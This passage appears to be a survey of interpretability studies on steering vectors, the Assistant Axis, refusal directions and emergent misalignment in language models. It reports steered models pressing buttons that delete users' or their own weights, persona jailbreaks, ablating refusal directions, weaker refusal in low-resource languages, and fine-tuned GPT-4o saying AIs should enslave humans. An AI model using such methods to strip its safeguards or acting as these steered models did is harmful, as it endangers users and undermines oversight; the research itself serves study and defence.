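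Tagliabue and colleagues ran the test closest to the Claude experiments, in which steered models choose between buttons. They used three sizes of Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned to stop automatically denying that they feel anything. Unsteered, the models pressed buttons that would delete the user's photos, another model's weights or their own in 0 to 5% of trials. When steered with a pain vector, they did so in 51 to 94%, even when the button offered nothing in return. Random and fear vectors of equal length had far less effect. When told to choose between a harmful and a harmless deletion, the pain-steered 32B model chose the harmful one 94% of the time, while its accuracy on factual questions stayed at about 69%. A sadness vector also led models to press harmful buttons when the alternative did nothing, but was much less likely to make them choose a harmful action over a harmless one. Tagliabue and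 colleagues conclude that the pain vector mostly disrupts harm avoidance, and that the models are not pressing buttons to escape pain.

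## The Assistant persona as an axis shared by several models

The emotion vectors in Claude track the feelings of whoever is speaking. A base model can speak as many characters, such as villains, poets and accountants, whereas a tuned model normally answers as one, the helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) reported that a single direction, which they called the Assistant Axis, measures how far a model is from that default character.

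### Mapping 275 characters

The team used three tuned models, Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With Claude's help, they drew up 275 roles, from "editor" and "consultant" to "ghost" and "leviathan". They wrote five system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) for each role, and each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. An AI judge decided whether each answer took on the role fully, partly (while still identifying as an AI) or not at all. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations at a middle layer over the full role-play answers and, separately, over the partial ones. Each average was a role vector. They dropped any group with fewer than ten answers, which left 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

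Next they ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors. Roles like evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end of the first component, and roles like bard, ghost and leviathan were at the other. They measured how closely each role's vector aligned with a given component in each model, then correlated those values between models. For the first component, every pair of models correlated above 0.92. The second component correlated at 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them, and Gemma's third component had almost nothing in common with Qwen's or Llama's.

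They also projected the answers each model gave without a role, as the default Assistant, onto the components. On the first component, the Assistant was almost at the edge, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. On the next nine, it was 27 to 50% of the way in.

For most of their experiments, Lu and colleagues used a difference in means instead of the component itself:

$$a = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i,$$

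where $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ is the mean activation on ordinary answers and the $r_i$ are the vectors for fully played roles. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in all three models.

| Model | Role vectors | Components needed for 70% of variance | Typical character when steered away from the Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | Nonhuman |
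| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | Human, with an invented past |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | Human or nonhuman, about equally often |

### Steering towards and away from the Assistant

The first steering test used 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which models usually play while still calling themselves an AI. Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to fully adopt the role. When Qwen is told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answers that Alibaba developed it, but with steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role, as when Gemma, playing a judge, called itself "the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft".

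The second test used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that tried to get around a model's safeguards by assigning it a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. The unsteered models gave harmful answers to 65.3–88.5% of these prompts, but to only 0.5–4.5% of the same questions without the persona. Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers significantly, and steering away increased them slightly. Vectors of equal length had opposite effects, so disturbing the activations can't by itself explain the result. Models steered towards the Assistant usually engaged with the topic but redirected it rather than refusing. For example, they answered a question about sabotaging businesses with advice on organising boycotts.

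### Drift in long conversations

Models also move away from the Assistant end without being asked to play a role, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had other AI models play users in 100 conversations in each of four areas, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models stayed close to the Assistant in coding conversations and mostly did so in writing conversations, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users wanted a particular creative voice. The models drifted most in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. In the messages that preceded drift, users typically disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, or demanded that it describe its experiences.

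A model's position on the axis depends more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position, so "drift" is not necessarily a gradual slide. The content of a user's message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer moved from the previous one. The movement can also reverse. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen take on the role of a broker of insider information, but Qwen returned to the Assistant's range after a series of ordinary how-to questions. It then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

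Fifteen turns is also short for a coding session. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models at 12 points in a coding session of 1,242 turns and found that drift was common but varied greatly between models, with average changes from −0.15 to +0.83 on a scale from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully the Assistant). These scores measure the models' answers rather than their activations, but they cast doubt on whether coding keeps a model in role indefinitely.

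To test whether position on the axis predicts harm, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening turns with different roles and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation. Models near the Assistant end very rarely complied. At the other end, the result depended on the character: "angel" and "demon" are about equally distant from the Assistant, but models playing the demon complied much more often. A low projection is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it can be harmless. For example, a model also moves away from the Assistant end when it writes rough, ironic prose at the user's request.

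### Keeping activations within a range

Constant steering can damage a model's abilities, so the researchers developed a lighter intervention, activation capping. It sets a floor $\tau$ for the projection and changes an activation only if it falls below that floor. With $u$ as the unit vector along the axis,

$$h' = h - \min(u \cdot h - \tau,\ 0)\,u.$$

With the unit vector from the earlier worked example, (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a floor of 4, the activation (5, 5, 1) has a projection of 7 and stays as it is. The activation (2, 1, 1) has a projection of only 2, so capping adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to give (3.2, 2.6, 1), which has a projection of 4.

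Lu and colleagues capped activations in eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama, setting the floor at the 25th percentile of projections from 912,000 earlier answers. Harmful responses to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary puts the figure at roughly 50%. A model that had complied 80% of the time would still comply 32% of the time after a 60% reduction, so capping is only a partial defence. Capping did not lower overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. But the team chose the layers and floor by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the results may be somewhat worse on new ones.

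Capping also helped in individual conversations. A simulated user who believed they were awakening an AI's consciousness mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen assured the user that they weren't losing touch with reality. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Qwen hedged and steered the user towards healthier behaviour.

### The axis before assistant training

The axis is already meaningful in base models. When Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on the tuned model's answers, the two models' first principal components had a cosine similarity of 0.93. This is modest evidence because the tuned model was trained from the base model, and especially because both processed the same text.

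Lu and colleagues used the axis from tuned models to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant end, the base models described more supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer spiritual or religious purposes. They also described themselves as friendlier and more helpful. The researchers infer that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters in the training text, and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during later training.

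On this view, tuning selects a region in a space of characters that the model already has. That would help explain why models from companies with different tuning methods have similar axes, since their base models learned from similar text. It would also explain why drift and persona jailbreaks are possible, because the other characters remain in the model after tuning.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found supporting evidence in OLMo 3 7B, whose developers publish snapshots from throughout its training. The study extracted vectors for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from very early snapshots could still steer the finished assistant. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their final versions, so training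 refined them considerably. Humour barely emerged before the end of pretraining. The pattern was broadly the same in Apertus 8B. Because the study examined single traits rather than the Assistant Axis, it supports the selection account only indirectly.

### Is it the same axis in every model?

The roles' positions on the leading component correlate above 0.92 between models, and the default Assistant sits at the edge. Both results are evidence of a shared axis because principal component analysis guarantees neither. The presence of a leading component in all three models is not evidence, since the method always returns one. Each model also wrote its own answers, so identical texts can't explain the agreement, though they might in the emotion studies. The agreement could still come partly from the roles and questions, which were the same for all three models.

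The leading component depends heavily on which roles are chosen. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) put the same 240 questions to models playing 75 social roles, from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank. The leading component tracked social scale, from individuals up to nations, and the default Assistant lay near the middle in most of the four models. In Qwen 3 32B, which Lu and colleagues had also used, the leading component explained 46% of the variance and had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the direction for social scale. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used a different set of personas in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and reports a leading component that runs between "refusal" and "frustrated".

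Even with Lu and colleagues' own roles, the leading component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles in Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3, and the default Assistant was not at one end. They therefore recommend using the difference in means for other models. The claim that Assistant-likeness is the main way characters differ holds for their list of roles in three models, and probably depends partly on how many roles unlike the Assistant, such as ghosts and bards, the list contains.

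The difference in means is more stable. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) recomputed it in Qwen 3 32B with a random 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, and got a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published axis. They then translated everything into 30 other languages. Similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886 with each other, so noise explains little of the gap. No human checked the translations, though, and errors in them could explain some of it.

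Despite these differences, the English axis worked almost as well as a language's own. Across nine languages, steering away from the Assistant along the language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful assistance than steering along the English axis. The English floor for capping transferred badly, because the model's default state in all 30 other languages was already below it, so capping would alter even ordinary answers. Yoo and colleagues saw the same relation between similarity and web text in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B.

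It also isn't clear how much of the axis reflects character and how much reflects prose style. A bard's answers differ from a reviewer's in nearly every sentence, and the researchers average the model's activations over all of those words. Yoo and colleagues found that the words most associated with the Assistant end were nouns such as "recommendations", while those at the other end were mostly Chinese literary terms. Qin and colleagues controlled for style by giving their 8B models identical text to process after different role prompts, and the roles kept their order on the social scale. The same control would help to separate role from style on the Assistant Axis.

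### Character needs more than one axis

The Assistant Axis leaves out most of what distinguishes one character from another. In Llama, covering 70% of the variance between roles took 19 components, and an angel and a demon can have the same projection onto the axis. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) analysed 385 trait directions and found that the first component (37% of the variance) reflected competence and the second (22%) reflected warmth, two dimensions that also organise people's impressions of one another.

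When Gemma 3 4B plays another role, it evidently keeps many of its Assistant features and adds others for the role, whereas a single scale implies that it just becomes less of an Assistant. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a small number of features from a large learned dictionary, to compare the default Assistant with four role-played characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories. At the three layers examined, role-play shared 30, 44 and 24 of the selected features with the Assistant, while stories shared only 1, 7 and 4. The model's projection on the axis can't show whether it has lost Assistant features or gained others.

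Refusal also appears largely separate. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports cosine similarities of −0.12 and −0.06 between the Assistant Axis and the refusal direction in one Llama and one Qwen model, so the two are nearly perpendicular. This fits the jailbreak experiments, in which models steered towards the Assistant mostly gave harmless answers instead of refusing.

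## Refusal: one direction or several

Refusal is the behaviour most closely associated with the idea of a single direction. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that one direction mediated refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Later researchers have mostly accepted that this direction affects refusal, but have disputed that it is the only one and that it represents refusal itself.

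### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. A user may ask a text-only model for a drawing, leave out the document they want summarised, or ask the model about its childhood. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts from four public test sets into 11 categories. Six concern safety and content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two cover things the model can't do or be, and another two cover requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last category comes from a test of over-refusal, which pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound similar.

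For each category, the researchers computed the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts that called for a refusal and on 32 harmless ones, using activations from just before the model's answer. They worked with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat, and published the full set of similarities for Gemma.

| Pair of refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
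| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Unsupported requests and unanswerable ones | 0.80 |
| Inappropriate topics and professional advice | 0.73 |
| Help with crimes and incomplete requests | 0.40 |
| General safety and treating the model as human | 0.23 |
| Over-refusal test and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

The directions form two clusters, one for the four categories about the model's limits and unclear requests and one for the other seven. The average similarity is about 0.65 within the smaller cluster, 0.71 within the larger one and 0.42 between the two. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions from separate samples of the same category had similarities of 0.97 to 0.99. The choice of harmless prompts probably explains a little of the variation. Ten of the eleven categories share one pool of harmless prompts, which gives their directions a common component.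 The lowest similarity in the table involves the one category with its own pool.

The categories might also differ only in subject matter. Joad and colleagues found that each category covered many of 18 subject areas. They then rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities and steered with the new direction, the number of refusals that cited the model's limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewrites had no such effect, and three rewrites of other prompts as safety prompts raised safety-style refusals only from 26 to between 30 and 33. These results partly support their conclusion that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing.

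### The same trade-off in different words

Steering a model towards refusing harmful requests also makes it refuse harmless ones. Joad and colleagues measured this trade-off on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. At the highest steering strength, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse roughly 90 to 100% of both kinds. We can learn little from this result alone about whether the directions differ, because a model that refuses nearly everything behaves much the same whichever vector caused it.

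Moderate strengths are more informative. At a strength of 30, the direction for help with crimes made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for treating the model as human had almost the same effect at a strength of 60, with rates of 100% and 66%. So some directions work at lower strengths than others, but none was clearly better at making the model refuse harmful prompts without also refusing harmless ones. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests was an exception and left both refusal rates at about half.

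The choice of direction had more influence on the wording of refusals. When Gemma was steered with the "human" direction and asked how to steal from an old lady, it replied that it was not a person and couldn't act in the real world. With the direction for incomplete requests, it said it didn't understand. These styles are less consistent across models than the trade-off is. The "human" direction made Gemma cite its own limits in every classified refusal, but Llama and Qwen most often cited safety.

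To explain this, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 16,384 features. For each category, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. At each of three layers, 878 to 893 of the top 1,000 features appeared in all 11 lists, and the researchers call these a shared core. Other features were specific to a few categories, such as those linked to legal disclaimers or short expressions of confusion. The overlap may be inflated, because a sparse autoencoder activates few features at a time and a list of 1,000 could include many that barely distinguish the two sets of prompts. Steering provides better evidence. Using the average of ten top features per category produced a similar trade-off, while random features had much weaker effects.

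A small example shows how a shared core can produce these results. Suppose a model refuses when the first of three coordinates exceeds 2, and the other two affect only the wording. Let the safety direction be (3, 3, 0) and the capability direction (3, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity is 0.5, a typical value in the study, but adding either one raises the first coordinate by 3, so both have the same effect on whether the model refuses and differ only in how they change the wording.

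Directions that are nearly interchangeable when added have different effects when removed. If a request the model can't fulfil produces the activation (5, 0, 5), removing the component along the safety direction leaves (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the model still refuses. The same operation turns the activation from a harmful request, (5, 5, 0), into (0, 0, 0). Joad and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry in all three models. Removing a safety direction left many refusals of unsupported and unclear requests in place.

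### Recognising harm and refusing

The usual method for finding a refusal direction compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers, so the two sets differ in both harm and refusal. Joad and colleagues held harm constant by comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmful ones, and the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 with the usual one. When they compared refused harmless requests with answered harmless ones, the similarity was about 0.10, though that direction was less stable.

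Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. In a chat model, a few formatting tokens separate the user's request from the answer. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token. At the earlier position, harmful requests grouped together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the later position, requests grouped by whether the model refused, so harmful requests that it answered lay closer to the harmless ones.

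Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone could not distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each request, "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". They infer that the refusal direction makes a model decline a request without changing its judgement of whether the request is harmful.

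The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing than the one for refusal, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. A vector that promotes refusing words would favour "No" regardless of whether the model represents the request as harmful. A commenter on Zhao and colleagues' LessWrong post raised a similar concern, and the reply was that the refusal direction mostly carries a shallow signal for producing refusal tokens. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) gives clearer evidence from a reasoning model. When the model was asked to classify a request, steering it against compliance produced "I cannot assist", while steering it against perceived harmfulness produced the answer that the request was safe.

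Measuring harmfulness at the last token of a request also has a weakness, because the activation there depends heavily on which token it is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of that token explained almost all the variation in projections onto the harm direction. After a correction for this, projections in models trained by the same recipe correlated at 0.74 on average, similar to the 0.73 to 0.80 for the refusal direction. The harm signal is therefore still consistent across these models, but an uncorrected projection may mostly reflect the last token. *HARC* (2026) nevertheless uses the same two positions and treats recognising harm and committing to refuse as separate steps. Later work seems likely to keep this separation, though the best way to measure harmfulness is less settled.

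### Across languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages and extracted a refusal direction for each language. The directions were nearly parallel in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Directions from English, German, Chinese and Thai also affected refusal in the other languages where models already refused reliably, which suggests that the refusal direction does not represent only English phrases such as "I'm sorry". Because the prompts are translations of one another, their shared content could explain some of the similarity between the directions, but it would not explain the effects on behaviour.

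In Gemma, adding the English direction eliminated harmful answers in most languages but only about halved them in Yoruba, the main exception. Wang and colleagues attribute failures outside English to poorer separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for two clean clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 to 0.32 for the four other languages in the comparison. Yoruba had the highest score of those four, even though Llama refused least reliably in Yoruba, so poor separation can't be the whole explanation.

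Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen 2.5 14B. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one and worked in several languages, although less well in Bashkir. The Bashkir and Tajik directions differed from the English one and had little or no reliable effect, even in their own languages. Adding the English direction nearly eliminated harmful answers in Belarusian and roughly halved them in Bashkir and Tajik.

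The model rarely refused in Bashkir or Tajik to begin with, so the difference in means had little refusal to capture, and this method returns a vector whether or not the behaviour is present. These failures are therefore weak evidence that Bashkir has its own refusal direction, and better evidence that safety training in well-resourced languages did not fully carry over. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found that, in three models and 18 languages, models often represented a request as harmful, but this representation was too weakly aligned with the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

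### Sufficient but not unique

The 11 directions of Joad and colleagues came from different kinds of refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found many directions for a single kind, the refusal of harmful requests. They searched by optimisation for a set of perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_n$ such that every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

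other than zero controls refusal. Such a set of combinations is called a cone. With two vectors it is a wedge, a quarter of a plane, and it contains infinitely many directions.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, but they declined less in larger Qwen models. The researchers suggest that a wider residual stream (5,120 dimensions in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B one) has room for more distinct directions.

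A model can have a cone of refusal directions even if a single variable determines whether it refuses. In the three-coordinate example, that variable is the first coordinate. The vectors (3, 3, 0) and (3, −3, 0) are perpendicular, but adding either one raises the first coordinate by 3, and adding any vector between them also raises it. All of these vectors are therefore refusal directions, so the model has no unique one.

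Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for stronger evidence of separate mechanisms. They first showed that removing one of two perpendicular directions changed how strongly later layers expressed the other, so being perpendicular does not make directions independent. They then required that removing either direction leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately met this condition and still affected refusal, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, they had more effect together than alone. This suggests at least partly separate mechanisms, but the researchers optimised every direction towards the same target answers, and the mechanisms could still feed into one decision later in the network.

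More than one vector can produce refusal when added and stop it when removed. In the example, (3, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 0) both do this for the harmful request, although they are 45 degrees apart. The cones found in real models also contain different vectors that do this, which supports Yao and colleagues' objection to Arditi's conclusion.

The evidence supports "a single direction" only as a claim about control. Across the models tested, the tendency to refuse behaves much like one quantity that many vectors can raise or lower. The difference in means is one of the effective vectors, whereas many other behaviours are harder to steer reliably. This does not show that models store refusal along only one direction, or that the direction represents harm. Joad and colleagues tested the shared trade-off only in models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they caution that different kinds of refusal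 may be easier to control separately in much larger models.

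## Misalignment that spreads from narrow fine-tuning

Researchers produce emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small dataset) on one narrow kind of bad answer. The model then also behaves badly on unrelated questions. In the best-known case, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment. As expected, the model then produced insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also wrote that AIs should enslave humans and gave harmful or illegal advice in response to innocent questions. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o.

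In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. These results suggest that insecure code alone does not cause the misalignment. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intent matters.

Researchers can use this behaviour to test robustness by fine-tuning several models on the same dataset and comparing the internal changes. They can measure these changes by running each fine-tuned model and its original on the same prompts and comparing their activations directly, since the two models' axes largely correspond. But the difference includes every effect of the fine-tuning, even those unrelated to misalignment.

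### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned. To find what had changed inside it, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare its activations on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning. They ranked the features by how much more active they had become, steered the model with each of the top 1,000, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

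The team called the strongest of these the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it is active on jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced answers in the style of a comic villain, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. In the main comparison, the rise in the feature's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the training answers were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%.

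Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or satire. The ten directions resemble one another more than random features do, but they have different effects. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas one sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. One direction can produce or suppress much of the misalignment in GPT-4o, but it does not account for all of it.

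Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suggest that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who gives such advice, because that character makes the training answers more probable, and this also strengthens the character's other habits. Their reinforcement learning experiments on o3-mini support this account. The model became broadly misaligned even though it received only a score for each answer, which carries far less information than a written example. That is easier to understand if the model had already learned such a character.

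A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), examined the features that became less active. The feature whose activity fell most is associated with explanatory, practical advice and is especially active at the first token of the assistant's reply. Restoring it by steering brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. Many of the features that restored alignment caused little misalignment when steered the other way. Similarly, in the experiments on the Assistant Axis, moving a model away from the Assistant made harmful answers possible, but how harmful they were depended on which character replaced it.

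### The same training in four model families

The OpenAI researchers analysed and steered these features only in GPT-4o. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small models from different developers on the insecure-code dataset. Each model's original weights stayed frozen, and only an adapter, a small set of added weights, was trained. The settings were the same for all four, except that Gemma was trained on shorter texts.

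The outcome measure was "code spillover", meaning how many of a model's answers to 115 prompts contained stray code or references to insecure coding. The prompts included everyday questions and covered subjects such as deception and power. Each model gave 4 such answers before fine-tuning and between 43 and 76 afterwards.

For each model, Syed computed

$$v = \bar h_{\text{tuned}} - \bar h_{\text{base}},$$

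where both means are over the same 115 prompts, at the last token of the prompt and the last layer. "Base" here means the chat model before this fine-tuning. Projection onto $v$ separated the tuned model's activations from the original's with 99.6% accuracy in all four families, which is 229 of 230 activations. Syed then subtracted $\alpha v$ while the tuned models ran, with $\alpha$ up to 1.

| Model | Answers with stray code, unsteered | After subtracting its own direction | Reduction |
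|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 83 | 32 | 51 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 70 | 32 | 38 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 55 | 17 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49 | 28 | 21 |

(The unsteered counts come from a new set of generated answers, so they differ a little from the earlier ones.)

Syed compared each result with random vectors, perpendicular vectors and directions from the wrong layer, all of equal length. A direction passed if its reduction was more than twice that of every control. The directions for Llama, Qwen and Ministral passed, while Gemma's failed against one random vector but passed against three others. Adding the direction to the original models had a much smaller effect, raising the count from 4 to 14 in Qwen and not changing it in the other three, so the direction is not enough to produce the behaviour.

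### Directions mapped between families

To carry a direction from one family to another, Syed fitted a linear map $W$ by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights:

$$X_{\text{target}} \approx X_{\text{source}}\,W, \qquad v_{\text{mapped}} = v_{\text{source}}\,W.$$

The rows of each $X$ are the two models' activations on the same prompts. Subtracting the mapped direction clearly reduced stray code in six of the twelve ordered pairs formed from four models.

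| From → to | Before | After | Reduction | Did a random vector achieve at least half? | Did a perpendicular vector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Llama | 79 | 33 | 46 | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma → Qwen | 70 | 27 | 43 | Yes | No |
| Qwen → Ministral | 55 | 30 | 25 | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma → Llama | 79 | 56 | 23 | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma → Ministral | 55 | 35 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Ministral → Llama | 82 | 69 | 13 | Yes | Yes |

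The last two columns show that random vectors had effects comparable to those of the mapped directions in all six pairs, and perpendicular vectors did in five. The table is therefore not good evidence that misalignment has the same direction in different families, although Gemma's direction reduced stray code in Qwen slightly more than Qwen's own did. Syed concludes that mapped directions influence behaviour, but that the influence doesn't depend on the particular direction.

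It is odd that random vectors worked here, because in the earlier test they changed the count by at most 2 on the same layer of the same Qwen, Llama and Ministral models. Each random vector has the same length as the vector it is compared with, so the most likely explanation is that the mapped vectors are longer than the earlier ones, and that any vector of that length disrupts the answer. Syed suggests instead that the target models are sensitive to disturbance near the misalignment direction, but that alone would not explain why random vectors had so little effect in the earlier test.

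Syed also describes Gemma and Qwen as "donors", whose directions work in other models, and Llama as a "receiver". If the length of the mapped vector explains the effects, this pattern may only reflect which maps produce long vectors.

A mapped direction could also detect the fine-tuning without controlling its effects. In eleven of the twelve pairs, the direction separated the target's tuned activations from its original ones with 72 to 93% accuracy. Accuracy was highest for Llama to Gemma (95% confidence interval 8 to 97%), but subtracting the direction in that pair had no effect.

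The families' directions may still be related. Syed fitted each map on only 115 prompts, while the four models' activation spaces have at least 1,536 dimensions, so the maps could easily have missed a shared direction. The choice of map also matters. For other steering vectors, *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) reports successful transfer with rotations and weaker results with plain linear regression.

### Stray code is a poor measure of misalignment

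Syed's classifier made no errors in the 60 answers that a person checked. But stray code is close to what the models were trained to write. When Betley and colleagues evaluated base models, they deliberately did not count an answer as misaligned just because it contained insecure code, and the OpenAI team's grader does not count code as misaligned either. In Syed's experiment, Qwen produced stray code in all 15 answers about power-seeking, but also in 7 of 15 answers to harmless everyday questions. The total also includes 15 prompts about coding.

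Syed's models have only 1 to 3 billion parameters and may not have become misaligned in the broader sense. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that training on insecure code caused almost no loss of alignment in the smallest models it tested, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest loss in one with 671 billion. Smaller models can still become misaligned after training on other datasets, such as bad medical advice. Syed also tried 12 further prompts on deception, manipulation and similar subjects. Steering helped in every model, but the measure was again stray code (in Qwen, the count fell from 9 to 3).

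Syed steered the last token of the prompt at the last layer, which further limits what the result shows. No later layer uses that activation, so it can influence the answer only through the choice of the first token. A vector that makes an answer less likely to open with code could produce the whole reduction. This would also help explain the results with random vectors, since a large enough push in almost any direction could change the first token.

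The near-perfect separation is less informative than it looks, because it compares a fine-tuned model with its own original on identical prompts. Small fine-tunes often add roughly the same vector to every activation, which separates the two sets of activations almost perfectly whatever the model has learned. In Gemma, the separation was 99.6%, although only 43 of the 115 answers contained stray code. The projection therefore mostly indicates whether the adapter is on and barely predicts which answers will go wrong.

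The means were 18.6 standard deviations apart in Llama and 614.4 in Gemma. Gaps that large should produce no errors, so the single error in each model probably comes from how the threshold was set.

The successful controls within each model should be interpreted with the same caution. With $\alpha = 1$, subtracting $v$ moves the tuned model's average activation exactly back to the original's average. As we would expect, the model then behaves more like the original, and a random vector of equal length does not have this effect. The controls show that the particular change made by fine-tuning affects the model's behaviour, but they can't show that this change represents misalignment.

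Training on secure code could have settled the point. Syed trained another Qwen adapter on secure code with the same settings, and reports an accuracy of 50.0% and an effect size of 0.0, compared with 99.6% and 95.5 for insecure code. Syed takes this as proof that the direction reflects the content of the training data. But a result of exactly zero is suspicious. If $u$ is the unit vector along $v$, the distance between the two means along it is

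$$u \cdot (\bar h_{\text{tuned}} - \bar h_{\text{base}}) = u \cdot v = \lVert v \rVert,$$

which is positive whenever the average has changed at all. An effect of exactly zero, with accuracy at chance, is what one would get by comparing a model with itself.

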